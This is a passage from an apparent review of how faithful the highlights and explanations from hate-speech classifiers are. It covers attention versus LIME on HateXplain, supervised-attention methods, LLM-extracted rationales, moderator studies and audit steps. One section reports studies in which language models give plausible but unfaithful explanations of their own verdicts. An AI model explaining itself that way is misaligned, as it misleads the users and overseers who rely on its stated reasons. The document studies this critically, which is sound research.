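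Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce the attention weights they tested. A network learns to calculate its attention weights along with everything else, but Jain and Wallace imposed theirs from outside, separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a verdict can have more than one valid explanation, and that attention could provide one of them.

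They proposed four tests of their own:

1. Force all the weights to be equal. On two news-sorting tasks this barely reduced accuracy, so attention there had little to explain.
2. Retrain the network from different random starting points, to see how much its weights vary anyway.
3. Give the weights to a simpler network that can't see context. On film reviews from the site IMDb, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights trained to be misleading. The original weights therefore contained real information about which words mattered.
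4. Train a whole new network to imitate the original's outputs while using different weights.

The fourth test partly supported Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter found networks with similar outputs and quite different attention, though the weights were less extreme than those found for one review at a time. They conceded that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a verdict. In their view, whether attention counts as an explanation depends on if the reader wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

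That concession mostly settles the question for explaining flags, because a flagged author needs a faithful explanation. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone who wants to score words faithfully would use attention when other methods exist for exactly that purpose. A 2023 survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models*, judged the wider dispute unlikely to end soon.

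Newer evidence doesn't favour the alternatives to attention as clearly as Bastings and Filippova's question implies. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests of seven language models, attention did better than gradients on short film-review sentences. In deletion tests, however, attention beat random highlights only 45 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the model. A platform that wants to highlight words by attention would have to test the weights on its own classifier, with posts like the ones it flags.

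## How faithful are the highlights of hate-speech classifiers?

The same classifier can produce a fairly faithful highlight or a much less faithful one, depending on how a researcher picks the words to highlight. Mathew and colleagues found this when they tested classifiers on HateXplain, and much of the later work uses the same posts and measures.

Three annotators labelled each of HateXplain's 20,148 posts, and the majority decided the label. The researchers dropped the 919 posts that got three different labels. They kept a tenth of the rest for testing and highlighted the five highest-scoring words in each test post.

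They trained BERT once on the labels alone and once with attention supervision, which also uses the human marks. They then highlighted each classifier's words in two ways, with its attention weights and with LIME:

| BERT trained on | Highlight from | Token F1 (match with people) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Attention | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Labels | LIME | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
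| Labels and marks | Attention | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Labels and marks | LIME | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

The last two rows describe the same classifier making the same decisions. Removing the five words LIME highlights lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.500 on average, and removing the five that attention highlights lowers it by 0.424. Keeping only LIME's words barely lowers it, while keeping only attention's lowers it by 0.160. LIME does better on both measures, so a platform that showed users the attention weights would be giving them the less faithful explanation.

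Both highlights have five words and explain the same classifier, so the objection by Edin and colleagues to comparing different classifiers doesn't apply. However, the test suits LIME, because LIME selects words by testing the effect of removing them, and comprehensiveness also measures the effect of removing words.

It is also hard to say whether 0.500 is good. Five words are more than a fifth of a typical HateXplain post, so removing any five might have caused some of the fall in confidence. Mathew and colleagues give no score for removing five random words.

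### Training attention to match people

To supervise attention, Mathew and colleagues averaged the annotators' marks for each post and turned the result into target weights that add up to 1. Marked words get large weights and unmarked words small ones. In a normal post, which has no marks, all words get equal weight. Training then penalises BERT both for wrong labels and for attention that differs from the target. A setting called λ (lambda) controls how much the second penalty counts.

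Mathew and colleagues report that raising λ improved classification, plausibility and sufficiency but reduced comprehensiveness. In other words, attention resembled human marks more closely, but removing the highlighted words had less effect on the verdict.

Their main results are less clear-cut than this summary. Supervised BERT's attention matched people less well than unsupervised BERT's, as the table shows, and its sufficiency was worse. This may be partly because the researchers chose λ for its effect on classification. In a BiRNN, the older kind of network, supervision made attention match people much better, raising token F1 from 0.369 to 0.506, but comprehensiveness barely changed, from 0.278 to 0.281.

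Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, identified a different problem with the target weights. If annotators mark nearly every word of a hateful post, the weights come out almost equal, as they do for a normal post, and BERT learns little from them.

Their alternative, Masked Rationale Prediction, trains BERT in two stages. In the first, BERT reads a post and is told whether people marked some of the words. It has to guess the marks on the others. With the invented post, "People from [group] are vermin and should leave", it might learn that people marked "vermin" but not "are", and have to guess about "should" and "leave". The penalty counts only the hidden marks:

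loss = −(sum over hidden marks of log p)

Here p is the probability that BERT gives to the correct mark. In the second stage, the researchers discard the layer that predicted the marks and train BERT on the labels alone. They hope BERT keeps what it has learned about context, but the second stage does not train its attention to match the marks.

On the same test posts, this version scored 0.479 on comprehensiveness with attention and 0.483 with LIME. Both scores are better than supervised attention's 0.424 but below the 0.500 achieved with LIME in 2021.

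Kim and colleagues also included a control, a BERT that got extra training in guessing hidden words instead of hidden marks. With LIME, its comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.434, so the human marks may have helped. But its sufficiency, −0.055, was the best of all the versions, even though it had seen no human marks.

### A closer match with no gain in faithfulness

Supervised Rational Attention, the method that Eilertsen and colleagues published in November 2025, goes back to supervising attention directly. Its training objective adds two losses:

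total loss = classification loss + α × attention loss

attention loss = average over all words of (share of attention − mark)²

The mark is 1 if at least half of the annotators who highlighted the post chose the word, and 0 otherwise. The second loss applies only to hateful or offensive posts with marks. The researchers set α to 10 for most of their experiments.

Suppose people marked "vermin", "should" and "leave" in the eight-word invented post. If all the attention goes to "[group]", that word and the three marked words each contribute a squared error of 1, so the attention loss is 4/8, or 0.50. If the three marked words share the attention equally, the loss falls to 0.17. It can't reach zero, because the attention shares add up to 1 and the marks add up to 3, but training to reduce it still shifts attention towards the words people marked.

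The method's highlights matched people's much better than those of the best earlier system. Its overlap F1, which counts spans that overlap by more than half, was 0.539, compared with 0.222. People had also marked most of the words it highlighted (precision was 0.937), but it missed about two in five of the words they had marked.

Comprehensiveness was only 0.417, lower than both LIME's 0.500 in 2021 and the 0.447 for the attention of a BERT trained without human rationales. Sufficiency was good, at −0.013. The paper's abstract calls the highlights "more faithful and human-aligned", but only the sufficiency score supports "more faithful".

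The highlights' length may explain some of the shortfall. High precision and low recall suggest that they contain fewer words than people marked, and removing a shorter highlight usually leaves the classifier more words to use. The LIME score also comes from a different classifier. These results therefore don't show that supervision made the highlights less faithful. But agreement with the words people marked more than doubled without any visible gain in comprehensiveness, and a platform that judged its highlights only by how sensible they looked would have considered this a great success.

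BERT has twelve layers with twelve sets of attention weights each, and Eilertsen and colleagues supervised one of these 144 sets, the eighth in the ninth layer. Training can make that set resemble human highlights while much of the evidence BERT uses passes through the other 143, so the highlights may not show what the classification depended on.

Their supplementary experiments fit this explanation. The correlation between the supervised set of weights and the human marks went from −0.084 with α at zero to 0.649 with α at 100, while the classification score stayed between 0.669 and 0.694 across the α values tested. Supervising any other set in the same layer worked about as well, with overlap F1 between 0.528 and 0.551. Eilertsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that training can make almost any part of BERT match the human marks without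 much effect on classification.

In one example, however, supervising BERT's attention changed its probabilities as well as its highlights. A hateful test post likens admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Ordinary BERT spread its attention over neutral words and gave "hate speech" a probability of 7 percent, while the supervised version attended to the metaphor and gave "hate speech" 39 percent. Both still chose the wrong label, "offensive". A single example can't show how often this happens. A better test would scramble the supervised attention weights in the finished classifier, much as Jain and Wallace did, and count how many verdicts change.

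Another example shows why matching human marks is a doubtful goal even for plausibility. A post tells someone to go back where they came from and adds that the writer doesn't hate all immigrants. Ordinary BERT gave most attention to "you", "go" and "back". The supervised version concentrated on "hate" and "all", which Eilertsen and colleagues describe as the words annotators found decisive. Many readers would think "go back" was the offensive part and the words about hate were the excuse.

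The gap in comprehensiveness is wider in Portuguese. Eilertsen and colleagues trained BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, on the Instagram comments in HateBRXplain. They compared it with an earlier team's BERTimbau classifier, highlighted with LIME and with SHAP:

| Highlight | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.670 | 0.909 | 0.024 |
| SHAP | 0.683 | 0.846 | 0.022 |
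| Supervised attention | 0.745 | 0.454 | −0.036 |

Eilertsen and colleagues argue that attention has an advantage because it comes with the prediction, whereas methods applied afterwards may not reflect the actual decision process. Attention certainly takes less computation to obtain, but removing the words it picked lowered the classifier's confidence only about half as much as removing the words LIME picked. The drop for supervised attention also varied a great deal between five training runs with different random starting points (standard deviation 0.114), so two platforms could use the same training procedure and get highlights of quite different quality.

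### Better highlights and fairer classifiers

One reason to want faithful highlights is to catch a classifier that reacts to the names of groups. Mathew and colleagues also asked whether training on human marks reduces this bias. They used three scores, each giving the chance that a classifier rates a random toxic post (hateful or offensive) above a random normal one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The scores differ in which posts they compare:

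- **Within a group:** toxic and normal posts that both mention the group.
- **Harmless mentions:** normal posts that mention the group and toxic posts that don't. A low score suggests that the classifier wrongly flags harmless mentions.
- **Toxic mentions:** toxic posts that mention the group and normal posts that don't. A low score suggests that it misses attacks on the group.

The researchers combined the results for ten groups with an average that gives most weight to the groups with the lowest scores.

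| Classifier | Within a group | Harmless mentions | Toxic mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT, attention supervision (2021) | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| Masked Rationale Prediction | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |
| Supervised Rational Attention | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |

Training on human marks seems to have helped in 2021 and 2022. Mathew and colleagues add that marks containing the names of groups helped reduce bias, which is a little surprising, since one might expect them to teach BERT to look for those names. Results also differed widely between the groups that posts were about, which the averages don't show. Even the best classifier scored only about 0.7 within posts about Asian people, and posts about Hispanic people seemed especially prone to wrong flags.

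In the last row, Supervised Rational Attention seems to miss fewer attacks on the groups than the 2021 method but to flag more harmless mentions, a trade-off that Eilertsen and colleagues also describe. However, their experiments suggest that attention supervision had little effect on these results. Their BERT scored 0.717, 0.717 and 0.817 with supervision switched off, and 0.716, 0.719 and 0.820 at the strongest setting. The differences from the earlier classifiers must come mostly from something else in the set-up.

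Without supervision, only about a quarter of the words that the chosen attention weights highlighted were words people had marked. With α at 10 or above, the share was more than nine in ten. The highlights would have suggested to an auditor that the classifier now relied on very different words, though its treatment of the ten groups had barely changed.

### The best method depends on the test

In May 2026, Muscato and colleagues compared these training methods on HateXplain and HateBRXplain. They tried several ways of combining the annotators' marks, including majority votes, unions and graded marks. They used attention to highlight words in every case.

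They also scored comprehensiveness in two ways. The hard version removes whole words. The soft version, adapted from Zhao and Aletras, weakens each word in proportion to its attention weight. Here are some of the results:

| Dataset | Training method | Marks used | Hard comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Masked Rationale Prediction | Majority | 0.479 | 0.652 |
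| English | Supervised Rational Attention | Majority | 0.417 | 0.442 |
| Portuguese | Masked Rationale Prediction | Majority | 0.158 | 0.123 |
| Portuguese | Supervised Rational Attention | Majority | 0.454 | 0.430 |
| Portuguese | Masked Rationale Prediction | Union | 0.218 | 0.606 |
| Portuguese | Supervised Rational Attention | Graded | 0.142 | 0.554 |

With majority marks, Masked Rationale Prediction does better in English, but Supervised Rational Attention does much better in Portuguese. A team that used the English results to choose between them for Brazil would have picked the worse method.

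The change between hard and soft scores is just as large. In Portuguese, Supervised Rational Attention with graded marks ranked last of the nine versions on the hard test but second on the soft one. With majority marks, it ranked first on the hard test and seventh on the soft one.

Hard and soft comprehensiveness were almost uncorrelated across all the Portuguese versions (0.01), but their correlation in English was 0.41. Hard and soft sufficiency were negatively correlated in both languages, −0.46 in English and −0.21 in Portuguese, so versions that did well on one test tended to do worse on the other.

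These correlations are rough because they rest on only about ten versions per language. Muscato and colleagues used one fixed random starting point, and the variation that Eilertsen and colleagues found between Portuguese training runs is large enough to reorder some middle ranks. That variation probably can't explain both a fall from first to seventh and a rise from last to second.

Muscato and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the purpose. The hard test seems more relevant to someone deciding which words to delete from a post, because they will remove whole words, not weaken them by 30 percent. The soft test suits a researcher who wants to use every attention weight.

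They also asked five people to rate the faithfulness of highlights from 1 to 5, based on whether the marked words had probably influenced the prediction and whether removing them would change it. For a post containing an explicit slur, four of the five gave the top score. These ratings are another measure of plausibility, since the raters could only guess what the classifier would do. Running the classifier without the marked words would have shown whether its prediction changed.

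### Adding a language model's words

*X-MuTeST*, presented in January 2026, covers English, Hindi and Telugu. It trains a classifier's attention to follow first the words that people marked, then the words that the classifier's own outputs indicate are important. It also prompts the language model Llama 3.1 for the hateful words, and highlights every word that either Llama or the classifier selected.

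To find the important words, the system runs the classifier on single words, pairs and triples. The paper's formula compares each output with the output for the whole post and gives more importance to a bigger difference. The formula can't be right as printed. In the made-up example from the previous section, the whole post scored 0.90, "[group]" alone scored 0.85 and "vermin" alone scored 0.35. The differences are 0.05 and 0.55, so the formula would rank "[group]" far below "vermin", although the group's name alone scores almost as high as the whole post. A meaningless word like "and" would rank above both. The published results are too good for such a formula, so the program probably measures how much the output changes when it removes the words.

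The table compares the full system with a simpler version that has the same underlying language model and uses human marks, but lacks the second training stage and Llama's words:

| Language | Version | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Simpler | 0.474 | 0.837 | 0.080 |
| English | Full | 0.513 | 0.843 | 0.051 |
| Hindi | Simpler | 0.401 | 0.726 | 0.561 |
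| Hindi | Full | 0.434 | 0.748 | 0.477 |
| Telugu | Simpler | 0.575 | 0.724 | 0.075 |
| Telugu | Full | 0.623 | 0.746 | 0.045 |

The full system is better than the simpler one on every measure, but it adds both extra training and Llama's words. The gains could come from either or both, and no result isolates the effect of adding the words.

That result would be useful because Llama lists hateful words without using the classifier, so its list has the same weakness as a span tagger's output. Combining the list with a faithful highlight could even improve the scores while making the explanation worse. In the made-up example, the classifier relies mainly on "[group]". Highlighting only that word gives a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.05. If Llama adds "vermin", the scores improve to 0.75 and −0.06, but readers now see a sensible pair of words and can't tell that the classifier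 relied mainly on the group's name.

A combined highlight could stay faithful if the system removed each word Llama suggested from the post in turn, reran the classifier and highlighted the word only if the classifier's score fell. Or the system could show the two sources in different colours, with a note that one marks words that influenced the flag and the other marks words that readers may find hateful. *X-MuTeST* defines an agreement score, the number of words that both sources chose divided by the number that either chose. If this score is low, a platform could decide not to present the combined highlight as the reason for a flag.

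The paper reports no comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores for Llama and the other language models it tested, on the grounds that they don't provide probabilities for their decisions. These metrics therefore can't be used to test whether the words Llama picks explain its own verdict, but they can still be used to test whether those words explain the classifier's verdict, which is what matters for the combined highlight.

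The Hindi and Telugu results need extra caution. For Hindi, a sufficiency of 0.477 means that the classifier is much less confident when given only the highlighted words, so important evidence lies outside the highlight. A BERT with the 2021 attention supervision, highlighted with LIME, had a lower sufficiency, 0.211, on the same data. The Telugu posts average 6.5 words, and the researchers tested the top five. If they counted whole words, they highlighted most of a typical post, and almost any method would do well on sufficiency.

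### Making the highlight part of the decision

Some designs try to avoid these problems by building the explanation into the classifier. Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021), in *ToxCCIn*, start from the assumption that a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic span. Their model gives every word a toxicity score and uses the highest one as the score for the whole post:

toxicity of post = max(toxicity of word 1, toxicity of word 2, …)

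If "vermin" scores 0.93 and no other word scores higher, the post scores 0.93. The model learns from labels for whole posts and from marked words at the same time, and weights them equally.

This didn't reduce accuracy. On a test set that included many harmless comments containing words like "troll", the BERT version scored 0.891, compared with 0.813 for an ordinary BERT classifier. Annotators also compared the new model's three highest-scoring words with those from logistic regression, a simple method that adds up a fixed weight for each word. Among posts where the annotators agreed with each other, they preferred the new model's words for 54 percent and logistic regression's for 24 percent.

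The preference study measures plausibility, and Xiang and colleagues define an interpretable model as one whose words people would consider a reasonable justification. But the design does guarantee that the highest-scoring word sets the post's score, which isn't true of a word with a high attention weight. The other two words in the explanation don't set the score.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because BERT calculates each word's score from the whole sentence. Xiang and colleagues found a good example while examining errors. The model wrongly flagged the comment "I have never seen a suspect identified as a 'brown' man", with "brown" as its most toxic word. They then changed the word "suspect" and left "brown" alone:

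| Word in place of "suspect" | Score of "brown" |
|---|---|
| mom | 0.141 |
| girl | 0.334 |
| suspect (original) | 0.527 |
| prisoner | 0.717 |
| scammer | 0.972 |

The highlight always fell on "brown", which ranked as the most toxic word every time, but the classification depended on the word next to it. Removing "never" raised the score to 0.762. An author who saw only "brown" in red could not tell that the score depended on the combination of skin colour and crime.

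Redundant insults also remain a problem for authors when the maximum is used. If a post contains two insults that score 0.95 and 0.94, deleting the first lowers the post's score by only 0.01.

The design can show auditors when a classifier scores a comment highly for a bad reason. BERT splits unusual words into pieces, and in a sarcastic comment about a "magnificient" politician, the most toxic piece was the final "nt", with a score of 0.979. Xiang and colleagues suspect that it scored highly because it also occurs in "ignorant" and "arrogant". A highlight trained only to look reasonable might well have hidden this. The fixed-rule taggers that Piano and colleagues tested offer a similar guarantee and have the same limit, since they also read each word in context.

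*Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales* (Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that its system, SHIELD, is faithful "by construction". GPT-3.5 lists the hateful phrases, derogatory terms and swear words in a post. One BERT-type model turns this list into numbers, another does the same for the full post, and a final network uses both to classify the post.

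SHIELD takes the idea from an earlier design called FRESH, in which the final classifier receives only the extracted words. That restriction supports the claim of faithfulness, because the classifier can't use words it never receives. SHIELD also gives the classifier the full post for context, so the classifier could reach its decision without using the extracted words.

The accuracy figures don't rule this out:

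| Posts from | Post only | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Gab | 96 | 96.3 |
| Reddit | 94 | 94.5 |
| YouTube | 71 | 70 |
| Twitter | 56 | 64 |
| Implicit hate dataset | 78 | 78 |

Nirmal and colleagues are encouraged that accuracy held up, since interpretable models often lose some. But we would also expect nearly equal accuracy if the final network mostly relied on the full post. Only the Twitter result suggests that the extracted words made much difference, and Nirmal and colleagues say this result needs more analysis.

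Even if the network uses the list, its prediction may not depend on which words are on it. The instructions tell GPT-3.5 to answer "non-hateful" if it finds nothing. The network could learn to detect that answer and so copy GPT-3.5's verdict, whatever words appear in the other lists. The same could happen in a stricter design that hid the full post.

Nirmal and colleagues compared the extracted words with human marks in HateXplain and found considerable overlap, which again concerns plausibility. They leave better ways of evaluating faithfulness to future work. A simple check would be to keep each post but replace its list of extracted words with the list from another hateful post. If the verdict almost never changed, the listed words would not be the reason for it.

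### Do language models give their own reasons?

A platform can skip the separate classifier and ask a language model to judge the post and explain its judgement. The explanation then comes from the system that made the decision, but it could still be wrong about what caused the decision.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested how faithful language models' explanations are when they answer questions. It identified which concepts in a question most affected a model's answer, then checked whether the model's explanation mentioned them. It found plausible but unfaithful explanations across three language models and two sets of questions, and warns that such explanations can make users too confident in a model's decisions. The models were not moderating posts, so the result shows that the problem exists but not how common it would be on a social network.

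In the Hindi results in *X-MuTeST*, Llama 3.1's lists of hateful words matched human marks almost as well as the full system's (token F1 of 0.426 against 0.434), but it classified only 52 percent of posts correctly. About two-thirds of the posts were harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would have been more accurate. Llama's classification accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged nearly every hateful post and about seven in ten harmless ones. Someone who checked only the word lists would have greatly overestimated how well it classified posts. Llama 3.1 is well behind current models, and a newer one would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but its word lists would still need to be checked alongside its classifications.

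The method of *Walk the Talk?* would be easy to adapt to moderation. Suppose a model flags the invented post and explains that it compares people to vermin. A tester could replace [group] with another protected group and ask again several times, since a language model's answers can vary. The stated reason applies equally to both versions, so if the model regularly flags only one, its explanation has left out something that decided the outcome.

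## Do highlights help moderators and auditors check a flag?

Moderators and auditors need different things from a highlight. A moderator decides whether a single flagged post breaks the rules, perhaps after its author appeals. Any highlight that leads the moderator to the relevant words can be useful, even if the classifier ignored those words. An auditor looks at many flags from the same classifier to find out what triggers them, and so needs faithful highlights, which mark the words the classifier actually relied on.

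Classifiers still make too many mistakes for platforms to do without moderators or auditors. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) considered a system that would act on every tweet an AI model flagged as hateful. In every language studied, the system would either moderate a lot of harmless content or miss a substantial share of the hate speech. Among the 0.5 percent of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38 percent were offensive but did not target a protected group.

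### Checking a single flag

The best evidence on professional moderators comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), which asked 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. Each moderator saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a general description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged spans. The order of the three settings varied between moderators.

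A tagged span is a highlight with a label that links it to the policy. In the invented post "People from [group] are vermin and should leave", the tags might mark "People from [group]" as the target and "are vermin" as a dehumanising comparison. The general description would be a paragraph about dehumanising language that could accompany many other posts.

The tags cut the average time per post, 18.14 seconds, by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 percent. Over 800 posts, that saves about 18 minutes of a four-hour job. The general description made no measurable difference to speed. Nine moderators were significantly faster with tags, thirteen showed no clear change and three were slower. The three slower moderators had all started with the tagged posts, so they may still have been getting used to the material.

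Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly. Without any explanation, the moderators' accuracy ranged from 73 to 92 percent, and some answers marked wrong may have been correct, because the answer key came from crowd workers. In a survey afterwards, 84 percent preferred the tags, and 60 percent said they had used them consistently. Most had looked at the general description only when in doubt.

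Calabrese and colleagues took these tags from human annotations because the best published model for producing them scored only 53 out of 100. They then added errors so that 80 percent of the posts had correct tags. The time saving therefore depends on a much better tagger than the one available to them. They didn't test highlights without labels, so some of the benefit may have come from naming the type of violation.

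Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) used machine-made highlights in a larger study, *Hate Explained*. They trained a span tagger on spans that GPT-4o had marked in posts. One version marked hateful intent, such as threats and derogation, and another marked mentions of groups. One hundred crowd workers each judged about 63 posts from ElSherief and colleagues' collection of implicit and explicit hate.

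| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Seconds per post | Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 67% | 27.0 | – |
| Intent highlights | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random version of intent highlights | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group highlights | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random version of group highlights | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |

Intent highlights improved accuracy by 12 percentage points. Group highlights improved it by only one point, though participants rated them nearly as useful, so usefulness ratings are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. Other participants saw the classifier's confidence instead of highlights and were right 71 percent of the time.

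The gain from intent highlights may overstate how much they helped people understand the posts. A tagger trained to find hateful intent will tend to mark more words in hateful posts than in harmless ones. Participants could then have taken a highlight as a hint about the answer, which the random highlights did not provide.

The intent highlights also slowed people down by 23 percent, whereas the tags made Snapchat's moderators faster. This may be because Snapchat's moderators were professionals and had 800 posts to get used to the tags.

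Carvallo and colleagues also inserted the tags into posts before giving them to a classifier, HateBERT. On ElSherief and colleagues' posts, its F1 score was 72.9 without tags, 79.1 with intent tags and 61.1 with group tags. Drawing attention to group names seems to have made the classifier worse. As with SHIELD, the classifier still received the full post, so even the intent tags don't explain its classifications.

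### Can a wrong highlight mislead a reviewer?

Calabrese and colleagues provide a partial answer. They gave one in ten posts tags that wrongly suggested the post broke a rule. One such post quoted an insult to women and told the speaker to shut up, but the altered tags left out the sign of disagreement. Moderators were not significantly less accurate on these posts than on harmless posts without tags.

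Another tenth of the posts were hateful but had the wrong words tagged. Accuracy didn't fall on these posts either, but this is weaker evidence. A moderator who believed the wrong tags would still have reached the right verdict, because the post did break the rules.

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) reports an experiment with a much less reliable model. 480 crowd workers saw Wikipedia comments and predicted what share of other readers had called each one toxic, choosing from four ranges (0–25, 25–50, 50–75 or 75–100 percent). The researchers deliberately included many comments that the model misjudged, so it was right only 37.5 percent of the time and people could do well only by recognising its mistakes.

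The highlights came from the model itself. One part selected words, and another made the prediction from those words alone. The table shows the results for four of the six groups:

| Shown with the comment | Correct answers | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
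| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

People tended to follow the prediction, doing better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Highlights did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Considering the prediction slowed people down, but highlights removed that delay.

Highlights without a prediction made people miss more toxic comments but wrongly judge fewer harmless ones toxic. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the coloured words and overlooked toxicity elsewhere. A moderator could make the same mistake and clear a correctly flagged post if the highlight covers only a mild word and leaves out a worse phrase further on.

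*Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested highlights from LIME, which estimates which words a classifier relied on. The 283 crowd workers judged twelve tweets that the classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate. Half of the flags were wrong, and all were among those the classifier was least confident about. Workers who saw the LIME highlights were right only 48 percent of the time, and the study reports no significant gain over showing no explanation. A faithful highlight could in principle expose a false alarm by colouring only a group's name, but people would have to recognise that as a sign of a mistake.

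The highlights did make the work less unpleasant. Participants' negative feelings rose by 1.7 points during the task with highlights and by 3.4 without an explanation, on a scale with a range of 24 points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because people could look at a few coloured words without taking in the whole sentence. Reading this way can also make reviewers miss things.

The clearest evidence that people can be misled comes from written explanations. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to generate two explanations for each of 100 tweets, one saying that the tweet was hateful and one saying that it wasn't. Without an explanation, people rated the tweets labelled as normal 3.16 out of 5 for hatefulness on average. The average rose to 3.64 when they read that the tweet was hateful and fell to 2.73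 when they read that it wasn't.

Wang and colleagues report that explanations led people to misjudge about 20 percent of the tweets. Some of those judgments might have changed anyway, because three different people judged each tweet in each round. Showing both arguments left the average rating almost unchanged, at 3.14. But reading both takes time. The longer pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 participants never scrolled to the end.

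Good written explanations can help people judge whether a post is toxic. In *BiasX* (2023), Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave people explanations of the prejudice a post implied. On toxic posts that were hard to recognise, explanations by experts improved accuracy by 7.2 percent and those from GPT-3.5 by 2.4 percent. Today's models may write better explanations than GPT-3.5, but a wrong explanation is more dangerous when it is more persuasive.

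A wrong highlight may sway reviewers less than a wrong written explanation, because a few coloured words make a weaker argument than a paragraph, but none of these studies compares the two directly. Snapchat's results suggest that experienced moderators can resist some wrong tags, at least when most tags are right and they are told to judge the post instead of the explanation.

### Choosing what to read

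Some moderators may prefer not to read every hateful word. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 80 people, eleven of them with moderating experience, judge 100 comments for a fictional Korean news site. One group saw the target of each comment in grey and the offensive expression underlined. A second group saw the target masked, and a third saw a milder paraphrase of the offensive expression. The fourth saw both the mask and the paraphrase but could click to reveal the original words.

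Participants used these markings to decide what to read. One judged comments mainly by the underlined words. Another revealed a masked target only when the verdict depended on who it was, since blaming criminals for a country's downfall is different from blaming women. A third often skipped the original wording and revealed an offensive expression only twice.

Accuracy stayed between 75 and 80 percent in all four groups, with no significant differences. The two groups that saw paraphrases took about 25 minutes instead of 18, and nobody was measurably less tired or upset. Masking the word for the target also hid some slurs, because that word was itself the insult. When participants later reviewed their decisions, they wanted to delete some of the comments they had kept.

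All four groups saw markings, so the experiment can't show whether markings are better than plain text. So that the markings wouldn't give away the answer, Park and colleagues also marked ordinary words in the harmless comments. The markings were human annotations that the researchers had checked. An automatic tagger would sometimes miss the offensive phrase, and a moderator who reads mainly the marked words would then probably miss it too.

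### Finding a pattern across many flags

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still have a serious fault. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained one that correctly classified about 94 percent of 4,000 news comments. It flagged 314 as toxic, and 118 of those flags were wrong. Attributions for selected mistakes sometimes put most of the weight on a single word, such as an expletive or a political term. A few selected examples can suggest a fault, but an auditor needs many more to know whether it is common.

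Kennedy and colleagues used averages to find that their BERT classifier overreacted to group names. To measure a word's importance, they had a language model vary the text around it. Each time, they compared the classifier's hate score with and without the word:

importance = average over varied contexts of (score with the word − score without it)

Varying the context helps separate a word's effect from that of the sentence around it. The researchers then averaged each word's importance across the test posts and ranked the words. Besides slurs and group names, the top twenty included "nitrous". It begins with the same letters as a slur, so the cause may be a word piece that the two share, as with "magnificient". Few auditors would think to test "nitrous", so a ranked list can reveal faults nobody suspected.

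An audit by highlights has four steps:

1. **Collect flags.** Take a random sample of flagged posts and have people decide which flags are wrong. Add harmless posts about several groups, whether or not the classifier flagged them.
2. **Combine the attributions.** Average each word's attribution across the posts and rank the words, leaving out any that appear only a few times.
3. **Compare groups.** Check whether some groups' names get higher attributions, and whether harmless posts about those groups get more wrong flags.
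4. **Replace words.** Swap one group's name for another's, leave the rest of the post alone, and run the classifier again.

Suppose an auditor has 100 harmless posts about each of two groups. The name of group A has an average attribution of 0.41, and the classifier flags 30 of the posts about it. The name of group B has an average attribution of 0.08, and the classifier flags 4. The names may still not cause the difference, because people may mention group A more often in reports of violent crime.

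The auditor therefore replaces group A's name with group B's in the 30 wrongly flagged posts. If 24 of the flags disappear, those flags depended on the name, and the other six need another explanation. The auditor should also try the reverse swap on the posts about group B. The new sentences have to make sense, since a post about one religion's festival may sound odd with another religion's name.

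An auditor can use attributions to choose which words to test, then replace those words to see whether the verdict changes. The replacement step matters because attributions can miss a bias, as Balkır and colleagues found when LIME gave "Muslims" a score near zero.

Auditors can do much of this from outside a company, because deletion and LIME need only the classifier's scores. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI and Amazon, without seeing inside any of them. The services often relied on group terms such as "black", and they tended to flag reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate). On a much smaller scale, in *RECAST*, Wright and Shaikh (2021) let ordinary users look for faults by editing a comment and watching its toxicity score change.

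### Correcting the fault in training

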